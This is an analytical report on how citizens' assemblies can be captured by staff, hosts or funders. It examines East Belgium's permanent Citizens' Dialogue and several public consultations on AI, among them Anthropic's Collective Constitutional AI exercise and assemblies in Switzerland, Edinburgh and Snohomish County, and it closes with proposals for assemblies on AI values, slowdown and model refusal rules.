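A Citizens' Council of 24 people convenes assemblies of 25 to 50 people, each on a single topic. Assembly members are chosen by a lottery with quotas, and Council members by a second lottery among people who have already sat in an assembly. Under the original decree, Council members served for 18 months and a third of them left every six months. El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) reproduce the decree in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, a study for Luxembourg's parliament.

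The Council chooses the topic, decides the wording of the question by a two-thirds vote, sets how long the assembly will meet, and appoints the experts and the facilitator. It can also ask the Bureau, where the party groups set parliament's agenda, to remove an assembly member who has a conflict of interest. An assembly adopts its recommendations by consensus or by a four-fifths vote.

A small permanent secretariat handles organisation and money. Its staff are parliamentary civil servants, but the Council oversees their work, so they answer to both parliament and the Council. Vivant (2019), a party that did not sponsor the decree, pointed out in the founding debate that the secretary would prepare and lead the meetings of both citizens' bodies. It also wanted to stop party groups and the government from proposing topics, because it thought this could allow unhealthy influence.

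The assemblies can only advise, since the Belgian constitution reserves lawmaking for parliament and government. But parliament has to debate each set of recommendations in public with the people who wrote them, and give reasons if it rejects any. In a legal analysis, *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*, Clarenne (2023) thinks even this duty might be open to challenge. East Belgium's politicians avoided asking the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, for its opinion on their decree. The Council later accepted a similar plan in Wallonia, partly because that plan did not oblige parliament to hold a debate.

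### What the Council handed back

*What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (Junius, 2025) examines how vulnerable this system is to capture. From March to May 2023, Junius interviewed two designers, four Council members, ten assembly members and one parliamentary administrator.

In practice, the secretariat had much more control than the design gave it. Council members said they often followed its lead on the agenda because they found it overwhelming to make important decisions in an unfamiliar setting. The secretariat also drew up the shortlist of experts, and the Council had always accepted it. A Council member admitted that if the secretary manipulated the choice of experts or facilitators, the Council could find it very hard to detect.

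"Always" covers only a few cases, because the Council was just starting its fifth assembly in early 2023. The record also doesn't show whether the lists were so good that nobody had a reason to change them, or whether the Council didn't know enough to object. To tell which, a researcher would need the names that the secretariat considered and left out.

A shortlist can control the result even when the Council chooses freely from it. Suppose the secretariat knows of 30 suitable experts and lists ten, from whom the Council picks six. The Council can choose among 210 combinations, but if the secretariat has left out the only three experts who oppose the minister's plan, none of those combinations includes an opponent.

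Published descriptions of the system disagree about who chooses the experts. Junius says the Council formally has this power. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies, says the assembly chooses them. A short case study by Carnegie UK (2026) says the secretary invites the experts and selects the facilitator, which is closer to what Junius found in practice.

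The Council also handed off much of its follow-up work. It was supposed to check whether the government carried out the assemblies' recommendations, but it asked the secretariat to do this and report back. One member called the task a full-time job and thought a professional should do it. Civil servants told the administrator that they often had to guess what a recommendation meant, so they too had a good deal of freedom in carrying it out.

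### Why control moves to the staff

Council members let the secretariat find the experts, and nobody interviewed described a power grab. The members' limited time and pay make this unsurprising. The Council meets about once a month, so if each meeting lasts three hours, a member spends 36 hours a year on the job, compared with around 1,600 for a full-time official. The regional newspaper GrenzEcho (2019) reported an attendance fee of €37.50, doubled for meetings of more than four hours, so a member who attended 12 short meetings would earn €450 a year.

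Rotation widens the knowledge gap between Council members and permanent staff. The sixth assembly submitted its recommendations in November 2024, and *Ausschuss II*, a committee record from the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, shows that parliament adopted the final report on them in March 2026, more than 16 months later. Under the original terms of office, at most eight of the 24 Council members serving at the start of that period would still have been serving at the end, while the permanent staff would have known the whole history.

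Each decision to delegate is sensible on its own, but together they shift actual control from the Council, which holds the formal power, to officials. A company that wanted a particular question chosen would formally have to win over 16 of the 24 Council members, but in practice it might need only the official who prepares the options. The administrator Junius interviewed was aware of this and said it was sometimes uncomfortable "to realize how much subtle power we hold".

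Landa and Pevnick predicted that a lottery-selected lawmaking chamber with high turnover would depend on permanent officials. Something similar happened in East Belgium, though the body there has a much smaller job and cannot make law.

Control also shifted towards a minority of the citizens. In the first assembly, on care, a few members drafted the recommendations between the second and third of its four meetings. *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) reports few substantial changes after that. Junius found that the members who returned to speak in parliament were mostly older, highly educated men. Politicians therefore discussed the recommendations with a group that lacked the balance of age, sex and background that quotas had given the assembly.

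### Independence from politicians has a price

For the first assembly, the Council deliberately considered only topics suggested by the public, although party groups could also suggest them. It received 23 suggestions. It discarded ten that were outside the Community's powers or too tied to one place or person, and collected signatures for the other 13. Only two topics, care workers and inclusive education, reached the required 100 signatures, and they became the assembly's first two topics.

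Politicians and officials had almost no part in the deliberations that followed, apart from one minister's question-and-answer session. This protected the members from steering, but it also left them poorly informed about existing policy and about what the Community was legally able to do. Gebauer and colleagues classified parliament's and the government's responses to all 45 recommendations from the two assemblies:

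| Response | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 2 | 6 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Already exists | 4 | 5 |
| Rejected | 1 | 9 |

One in five recommendations asked for something the authorities said already existed. The pandemic also disrupted both assemblies, and the second lost members, which probably explains why some of its recommendations were rejected. Gebauer and colleagues attended the assemblies and the meetings in parliament but still found it hard to tell whether politicians were cherry-picking recommendations.

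The Council has since decided to give members an information booklet at the start. That should reduce wasted recommendations, but someone has to write it, and Council members had already told Junius they lacked the time for most of the work.

The duty to give reasons is also less effective if nobody reads them. Junius found that journalists had been interested in the new model in 2019 but rarely covered what the assemblies discussed or recommended. Bertelsmann Stiftung also describes regional coverage as sparse. It cites research from April 2020 in which only half the population knew that the model existed, but the first assembly had started only a month earlier, so that figure may be out of date.

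### Replacing a facilitator

Each assembly has only one facilitator, a private consultant, who therefore has a lot of influence. The best evidence for the design is that the organisers replaced one facilitator after assembly members and academic observers complained that he steered the discussion too much and was not neutral enough. The secretariat organised a meeting to hear all sides before he was replaced.

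In a one-off assembly, a complaint like this might have come too late to matter. But this institution was going to hire a facilitator again, and people outside the room were used to monitoring the process. Junius concludes that several bodies checking each other can make capture harder. The administrator also found it reassuring that both parliament and the Council monitored the secretariat.

But this was a relatively easy case. Everyone in the room could see how the facilitator behaved, whereas members would see no sign that an expert had been left off a shortlist. The episode also shows only that the system can correct a contractor with the secretariat's help, not that it could correct the secretariat. The members treated the problem as a poor match between the facilitator and the group, and most of those Junius interviewed had never considered that a facilitator might be corrupt.

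Some assembly members thought bribery would achieve little because everyone had an equal say and honest members would balance out corrupt ones. This is plausible for the final vote, where a four-fifths rule makes it hard for a few people to push anything through, but less convincing for the small group that writes the draft. The four-fifths rule would also let a little over a fifth of the members block a recommendation.

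As a further precaution, the secretariat uses mostly experts from Germany, who have no stake in East Belgium. This makes local favours less likely, but it may also make the information gap worse, since these experts are less likely to know which powers the Community has.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Junius recruited people who were available and willing, not a random sample, and 13 of the 17 had been through higher education. He interviewed only one administrator and no ministers, lobbyists, experts or facilitators. The study therefore leaves out anyone who may have tried to influence the Dialogue from outside.

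None of the 17 interviewees reported deliberate capture. That is weak evidence that nobody had tried it, because Junius was studying perceived threats and many interviewees had not thought about the subject until he raised it. A Council member also said that manipulation would be hard to detect. The interviewees' accounts of their own work are more reliable. Council members had little reason to falsely claim that they had handed their main tasks to somebody else, and the administrator independently described the same shift.

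How much of this applies elsewhere is less clear. East Belgium's politicians mostly have other jobs, and one Council member trusted them because they were "people like you and me". Members of a national assembly might be more suspicious of politicians, and the assembly could afford more staff of its own. But it would also be a more valuable target for capture than an advisory body in a small community.

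### Changes since the interviews

*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more active Council than the interviews do. The Council now regularly arranges meetings with ministers and committee chairs about the recommendations, and its representatives sit in on committee meetings, which goes further than the decree requires. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues have observed the Dialogue since its conception, so they know it well, but they are also among the people whose presence helps keep it honest. Their account suggests that the Council can take work back as it gains experience, though it still relies on the secretariat for regular progress reports.

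Longer terms may help. In 2024 parliament amended the decree to align Council terms with the assemblies, and a third of the members now leave after each assembly. With about one assembly a year, a full term would last roughly three years. But longer terms also help interest groups build relationships with members, as Landa and Pevnick warned.

The same amendment gave politicians more control over the agenda. At least one topic must now come from parliament's Bureau, though Pesch of the regional broadcaster BRF reports that the Council can choose from three suggestions. Party groups could always propose topics, but the Council was free to ignore them, as it did in 2019. Parliament wanted advice on matters it was about to decide, which could well make the assemblies more useful. It also dropped the requirement for 100 signatures, making it easier for the public to propose topics. But the Bureau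 can now keep an awkward subject off its own list, and Velghe and colleagues recommend watching how much control parliament exerts.

The *Themenaufruf*, the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's rules for proposing topics, also limits the Council's freedom by saying that a topic should not be a yes-or-no or either-or question. This encourages members to look for new solutions, but it makes an assembly unlikely to be asked whether the government should cancel a particular contract, the sort of narrow judgement that Bagg would give to an oversight jury.

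The decree has at least kept the Dialogue running through an election and a change of government. Elsewhere in Belgium, Saintraint notes, permanent assemblies still depend heavily on political will. In March 2024, Brussels passed a law creating a permanent climate assembly of 100 people. Only the regional government can convene it. When El Herfi and colleagues published their study in October 2025, the assembly was not yet fully set up, and the 2024 elections had put its future in doubt.

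The Brussels law also makes the region's environment agency the secretariat, so officials who work on climate policy would support the citizens who are supposed to advise on it. France requires its Economic, Social and Environmental Council to appoint neutral guarantors when it consults citizens drawn by lot, so the council picks the guarantors for its own consultation. In the German city of Aachen, according to *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*, an office in the city administration both supports the permanent assembly and monitors the independence of the procedure, so it has to judge its own work.

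## Public bodies on AI: what their own records show about control

Most of the evidence about public processes on AI comes from the companies, universities and non-profits that ran them. Only three of the seven processes in the table, those in Belgium, Switzerland and Snohomish County, chose their members by lottery. Anthropic used a survey panel, and OpenAI held an open call for teams. The University of Edinburgh gathered representatives of different sectors and describes no lottery. The only source used here for the OpenAI and Meta projects is Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which doesn't explain how Meta found its participants. "Not given" means that the organisers' report, or the article describing the process, doesn't include the information.

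| Process | Who paid | Who chose participants, and how | Who set the question | Who briefed | Who edited the output | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Not given | A survey company, from a panel | The researchers | Nobody; participants saw instructions and example statements | The researchers | A research model, and one principle in Claude's 2024 constitution |
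| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI, from an open call for teams | OpenAI set the theme | Not given | Not given | Ten prototypes |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022 to 2024 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Belgium's EU presidency, 2024 | Not given | The organisers, by lottery with quotas | Members, within the subject of AI | Not given | Not given | Not given |
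| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | A university AI centre and a foundation | The organisers, by weighted lottery | Members, within the subject of AI | Mainly a professor from the AI centre | Members, on a shared screen | Proposals published for others to consider |
| University of Edinburgh, 2026 | The university | Not given; no lottery described | The university | Mostly its own academics | The university | Recommendations sent to two governments |
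| Snohomish County, 2026 | Five foundations | A non-profit, by lottery | The county council | Academics, company leaders and others | Members | The council recognised the work |

### From 1,002 Americans to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether members of the public could supply an AI constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), each of whom worked for one of the two organisations, describe the steps in detail in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

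The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match the sample by race because they depended on the company's demographic tools. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but that figure also suggests the filter could have excluded a large share of adults, including people whom chatbots would later affect.

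Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted a statement as irrelevant if changing the constitution could not make the model follow it. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. They were probably right, but participants had to rely on the researchers' judgement of what was technically possible.

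To choose among the 275 statements, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*),

where each term is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. The cut-off was 0.723. If 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one supported a statement, it would score 0.54 and fail, even though about 79% of all participants agreed with it. A statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85% in each.

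*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because the larger group can't impose a principle that the smaller one dislikes. But it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. A principle that 5% of each group strongly opposed would still score about 0.90.

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted to make the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk that training would fail. This cut-off excluded more than half of the 275 statements.

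The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". At least two people worked independently on splitting and merging the statements and settled disagreements by consensus, which limited any one person's influence. But participants never discussed the statements with each other, and the process had no step for them to approve the final text. They also didn't decide what should happen when principles conflicted, which the researchers left to the model.

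### What the public constitution did to the model

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute differences between the models to the two texts.

The models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

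Huang and colleagues found a small difference in how harmful the models were. The standard model's rating was 22 points higher, which means it would win about 53% of direct comparisons. But they label this rating "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

The public model's answers to political questions were two to three percentage points less similar to Americans' opinions than the standard model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. A constitution that the public helped write can therefore produce a model whose answers are less like the public's opinions, which people who value impartiality may prefer.

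None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow a specific principle. Without that evidence, participants who win an argument over a principle may still have little effect on the model's behaviour.

Anthropic had considerable control over this process, but nothing in the paper suggests capture. The researchers published the votes, the code and both constitutions, so outsiders can change the cut-off and see which principles would have qualified. The participants' rules were used to train a chatbot, as participants had been told they would be.

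The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. According to the company's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on disability. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but those users had no vote on the constitution.

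### OpenAI's ten teams and Meta's forums

OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, paid ten teams to develop ways of asking the public about the use of AI. Nearly 1,000 applicants had responded to an open call for people to design these processes, not to take part in them as members of the public. OpenAI could therefore influence the results through its choice of which methods to test, without choosing anyone's answers. Landemore gives no sign that OpenAI favoured methods likely to suit the company.

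Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Later, in August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people and changed some of the rules. The company still decided which disagreements justified a change.

Meta's Community Forums let participants deliberate, which Anthropic's exercise did not. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality products. Meta ran that forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. In 2023 and 2024, it held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants, who discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

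Landemore thinks these forums proved that large-scale deliberation can work, but describes them as one-off pilots that measured sentiment. She doesn't report any product decision they changed. She is campaigning for AI companies to host a much larger public consultation, so she has reason to present the pilots as both promising and unfinished.

### Belgium: an open agenda and a late start

Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024 and convened a citizens' panel on AI. Wetherall-Grujić (2024), in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, reports that organisers invited 16,200 people, more than 1,000 expressed interest, and a lottery with quotas selected 60. A third of the members were aged 16 to 24, well above their share of the population. The organisers were open about this choice, arguing that AI would affect young people most.

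The organisers also left the agenda open. At their first weekend, members chose six areas to discuss, including defence, health and democracy. This limited the government's control over the agenda, but three weekends is not much time to cover them all.

The panel met too late to change the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, though it could still influence later policy. Members first met in late February, and the European Parliament held its final debate on the Act before their last weekend in April. One organiser said it would be "an amazing success" if the EU considered the findings in its plans for AI, or if a later presidency held its own assembly. By the second standard, the panel could succeed without changing any AI policy.

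### Switzerland: the host asks who should get research money

The Swiss assembly took place in November 2025 at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne. EPFL's AI Center organised it with the University of Geneva and paid for it jointly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specialises in lottery-selected bodies, designed and facilitated the meetings.

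The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents recruitment unusually well. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people contacted, 734 completed a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those, about 2.5% of everyone invited, volunteered for the assembly. Organisers drew 40 members from the volunteers, giving some better odds so that the group would resemble the population.

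Graduates made up 44% of questionnaire respondents and 49% of volunteers, but less than 38% of members. The share of people on the political right fell from 11% of respondents to 7% of volunteers, and the draw raised it to only 8% of members.

Members chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. In one, they asked politicians to guarantee lasting funding for AI research and development, and named EPFL first among their examples of possible recipients. EPFL, which had organised and partly paid for the assembly, therefore stood to gain from the proposal. EPFL professor Marcel Salathé had also given the main introduction to AI on the first day and another presentation on the second.

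This is a conflict of interest, but the evidence for capture is weak. Members approved the wording themselves while staff edited the text on a large screen, and according to the report, nobody changed it afterwards. Before the assembly met, 57% of questionnaire respondents already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members who shared that view could have proposed research funding without prompting. They also asked for taxes on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses and an independent body to audit ethical compliance, so they didn't simply endorse the technology.

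But the questionnaire can't rule out an effect of the briefing. People who distrust universities may have been less likely to answer, and a speaker can make research funding seem important without asking for money. On average, members said they viewed AI more favourably by the end. That could reflect better information, the choice of speakers, or both.

### Edinburgh: who asked for the supercomputer money?

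In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" on AI. The 99 participants came from government, health care, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The event used some methods from citizens' assemblies, but the university's report calls the participants representatives of public life and does not describe a random draw, so the event shouldn't count as evidence about how lottery-selected bodies behave.

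The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future*, published in May 2026, makes 16 recommendations to the British and Scottish governments. One is to provide long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts. The report says participants called for long-term funding commitments and agreed that governments should treat supercomputing like roads or energy grids. But it also says that the university is presenting the recommendations and that they are not a verbatim record of what participants produced.

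By the university's account, participants proposed the funding and the authors wrote the recommendation. How closely the two matched is uncertain. In each of three sessions, the 13 tables of participants each wrote three policy actions on cards, for a total of 117 cards. The 39 cards from the infrastructure session could show how many tables mentioned the supercomputer, but the report doesn't reproduce them.

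Participants had also heard the case from people with an interest in it. All three speakers in that session were Edinburgh professors, and one of them directs the centre that runs the supercomputer. At least ten of the day's 13 speakers worked for the university. The report cites an outside evaluation which found that the current machine had brought £4.3 billion to the economy for about £105 million in project spending, and gives the return as £8.30 for every pound. Dividing £4.3 billion by £105 million gives about £41, so the published ratio must include other costs that the report doesn't explain.

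The university appears to have had more influence on a different recommendation. Several tables called for a standing citizens' assembly on AI. The report then says the university "would be well placed" to be its institutional partner, without attributing this to any participant. The list of recommendations makes this partnership part of the request to government. The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, promotes the assembly but leaves out the university's proposed role in it.

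The two documents also differ on health data. According to the press release, participants wanted the law to require that private companies' access to Scottish health data benefit the public. The report recommends only "improved mechanisms and guidance" to ensure such benefits, which would bind companies less firmly than a law. There may be good reasons for the softer wording, such as disagreement between tables, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

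None of this shows that the university deliberately worked against the public interest. Long-term funding for a supercomputer might benefit the country as well as its host. The report also discloses the host's name, the speakers and the authors' control of the text, so outsiders can find the conflict of interest. Publishing the cards would have let them assess the conflict's effect.

### Snohomish County: how to use AI, or whether to

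Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3 to 1 to hold a civic assembly (an American name for a citizens' assembly) on the county government's use of AI. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), a Republican and a Democrat on the council suggested the subject. Civic Genius, the non-profit programme that ran the assembly, had already been looking for places to try the method.

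*A New Way to Hear from the Public* says five foundations paid for it, but doesn't name them. Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters using voter and tax records. People in neither set of records, probably including many renters who can't vote, would not have received one. To reach some of them, Civic Genius delivered about 250 more letters by hand to social service organisations and care providers. Members received $500 for about 40 hours.

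The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* described the question as how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient, which assumes that it should use AI. The county was already using several AI tools, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one member asked why they were there if the county had already made these decisions. Another had hoped to stop everything but came to see that as "completely not an option".

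Members still had considerable freedom in answering the question. They started with a blank page, and their one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution. That would allow officials to reject AI for a particular task, but not for every task.

Some members objected more strongly to how facilitators enforced the scope. One told KNKX that facilitators had dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres and kept returning to the main subject. The director of Civic Genius replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls directly. A few members wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to include them in an appendix.

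The county did control at least part of this subject, which weakens the argument that data centres were outside its power. In June 2026, the month the assembly finished, the council paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). That doesn't mean the facilitators were protecting anyone, since the assembly's topic was the government's own use of AI and members had only three weekends.

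The speakers included academics, a former prime minister of Norway and several people from business. One speaker was a city council member who also works for Dell, and another was the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in public procurement. Such companies may benefit when governments buy more technology. No county employees spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members said they would have liked to question the staff who would have to follow their rules. As in East Belgium, keeping officials away reduced one risk of the assembly being steered but left members less informed.

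Recommendations needed support from 80% of members, and 35 passed. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79%. If all 29 members present voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the threshold. The final report still listed the recommendation among the proposals with broad support.

The members' approval of these 35 recommendations did not make them county policy. Council members said they would consider turning them into law, and HeraldNet had reported that the council would explain which ones it accepted or rejected. The council formally recognised the assembly's work in July, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026). Recognition requires little of the council, so a better test will be what it does with proposals that constrain it, such as an oversight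 board for the county's AI systems.

### Who checks the organisers' accounts

Few of these processes had a clearly independent evaluator. HeraldNet said that an expert body would independently evaluate the Snohomish assembly, but the National Civic League, which Civic Genius belongs to, says the same body would also advise on the design. An adviser will understand the process well but may be reluctant to report that its own advice failed.

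The journalism also has ties to the Snohomish assembly. KNKX published the most critical account, but its reporter also spoke to the members and answered their questions. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* appeared with support from Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive had briefed the assembly and praises it in the article. The article discloses this and its facts may be accurate, but it isn't an outside evaluation.

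In the Swiss exit survey, 39 members gave EPFL an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. This is good evidence that they didn't feel pressured, but much weaker evidence about what the briefing left out.

Published accounts also tend to describe the choices organisers made without listing the alternatives. The Swiss and Edinburgh reports name speakers but not the people organisers considered and left out, and they don't include earlier drafts of the briefings. Anthropic's exercise, which had no lottery or deliberation, left the best data for checking how its organisers turned public input into a final text.

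Accounts differ even on basic facts, such as what led to the Snohomish assembly. KNKX says its reporting on local governments' use of ChatGPT helped prompt it, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says the county took up the question soon after that reporting. But HeraldNet dates the council's vote to July 2025 and the reports to late August. The reporting may have increased interest in the assembly, but it can't have caused the vote.

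The sources also disagree about how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says 40 residents began work in May, and New America's page for a November event still says 40 deliberated over three weekends. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped complete the recommendations. KNKX also reports 29 members.

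## Safeguards for an assembly that sets AI values or policy

In most deliberations on AI so far, the organisers chose the speakers and often the question. Several proposals from 2026 would give assemblies on AI much larger tasks, which would make them more attractive to capture.

### Starting with the companies and ending with the UN

Landemore proposes a three-tier process for the world to agree on a statement of what AI should do and should never do. In the first tier, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots to question hundreds of millions of people, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft online, helped by AI facilitators. The third would consist of local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

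The companies would supply the infrastructure for the first tier, and Landemore also asks their leaders for money. Governments would fund the third tier, and the United Nations would convene the final assembly to keep the companies from owning the process. She suggests broad opening questions, including who should govern AI, but doesn't say who would choose the experts.

Landemore concedes that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that outsiders would struggle to trace how a model turned users' answers into a draft. Using several models could leave a record of where they disagree, but a few companies would still control all of them. She points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But in the United States the correction took until 1920, and the later tiers of her proposal would start from a text that the companies'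 models had written. If AI advances as fast as she fears, those tiers may never happen, leaving only the draft over which the companies had the most control.

Others object to the companies' role. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should build the alternative, because neither the industry nor the universities it increasingly funds are independent enough to write rules that bind the powerful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out that AI companies also fund research on democracy inspired by assemblies, so this standard of independence would exclude many experts on assemblies. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, two contributors warn that online platforms can generate engagement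 without giving people real influence.

The UN has institutions that could host a global assembly. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the UN created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to embed assemblies in this kind of international governance. But the UN answers to its member governments, some of which are leading the AI race.

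### A witness that rivals would trust

In their proposal *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, discuss a promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The heads of both companies also said they wanted to slow down. Landemore and Tang think the race will continue anyway, because each lab and government fears that its rivals won't keep their word.

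The choice labs face between racing and slowing down has been compared to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and be sure of catching a hare. For example, a shared slowdown might be worth 4 to a lab, racing 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone 0. The lab then does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. More believable promises could therefore be enough to produce a shared slowdown, without a world authority to enforce them.

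Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness that every side trusts. They doubt that rivals would trust evaluators whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and national governments.

Such independence would rule out the two richest sources of funding. Foundations could pay, though some were founded with technology fortunes. Members would also need information from inside the labs, so a lab could still influence them by limiting what evaluators saw.

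The argument also depends on the payoffs. If a government thinks that racing while others slow down is worth 5, it will race even if it fully trusts them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds more like this game than a stag hunt.

The wording of the question would matter too. Hendrix compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording, though timing and samples may explain some of the range. Tang's opinion wouldn't fit a yes-or-no question. Tang told a Japanese broadcaster, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for the least understood systems should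 go to safer ones.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes two main jobs for assemblies. They would decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and later review whether institutions acted accordingly. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because this work requires speed and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits an assembly helped set in advance. Xiyue doesn't discuss funding or the choice of witnesses, though members would need a lot of expert advice to set limits for future emergencies. Bagg's case for narrow tasks would support only the job of reviewing institutions.

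In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) see a stronger case for a democratic process when a decision affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Rules about which requests a model should refuse often meet these conditions, because they affect people who never agreed to the model's use, such as the victims of a scammer who uses a chatbot.

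An earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas, published by Democracy Without Borders, would supplement or replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a worldwide assembly. The assembly's members could then have to make the urgent decisions that Xiyue would leave to experts.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a much more limited role. After a three-month briefing compiled by experts from government and industry, a council of 100 people would select three AI constitutions from a pool that included AI companies' own. Members would not have to draft a constitution, but whoever chose the constitutions in the pool would have much the same power as the commissions that chose the names that went into Florence's purses.

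### Which requests should a model refuse?

Suppose an AI company asks 100 people which requests its next model should refuse. The company wants fewer refusals because refusals drive customers to its competitors. Companies usually make such decisions internally. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cites Meta's internal guidelines as an example of rules that a small group sets behind closed doors.

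A company could tilt the result most easily by recruiting members from its own users. Suppose 30% of adults use its model, and 70% of them want fewer refusals, compared with 40% of other adults. Then 49% of all adults want fewer refusals, but so would about 70 of 100 members drawn from users. To prevent this, an outside recruiter could invite people from an address list, set a quota for AI use and hold a publicly checkable draw. This would take months and cost far more than emailing users. Organised groups could still urge their supporters to accept invitations and tell them what to do once selected. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, openly advised readers who joined a planned assembly to coordinate with experts on the "pro-safety side". A company could give its supporters similar advice in private.

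The question assumes that the company will release the model and that refusals are the right protection. Members might prefer age checks, or no release at all. They could have the right to reword the question by a two-thirds vote after the first weekend. If they did, the organisers would have to find new witnesses at short notice, and the company might ignore the answer to a question it hadn't asked. Members would also have only one weekend to notice what the original question left out.

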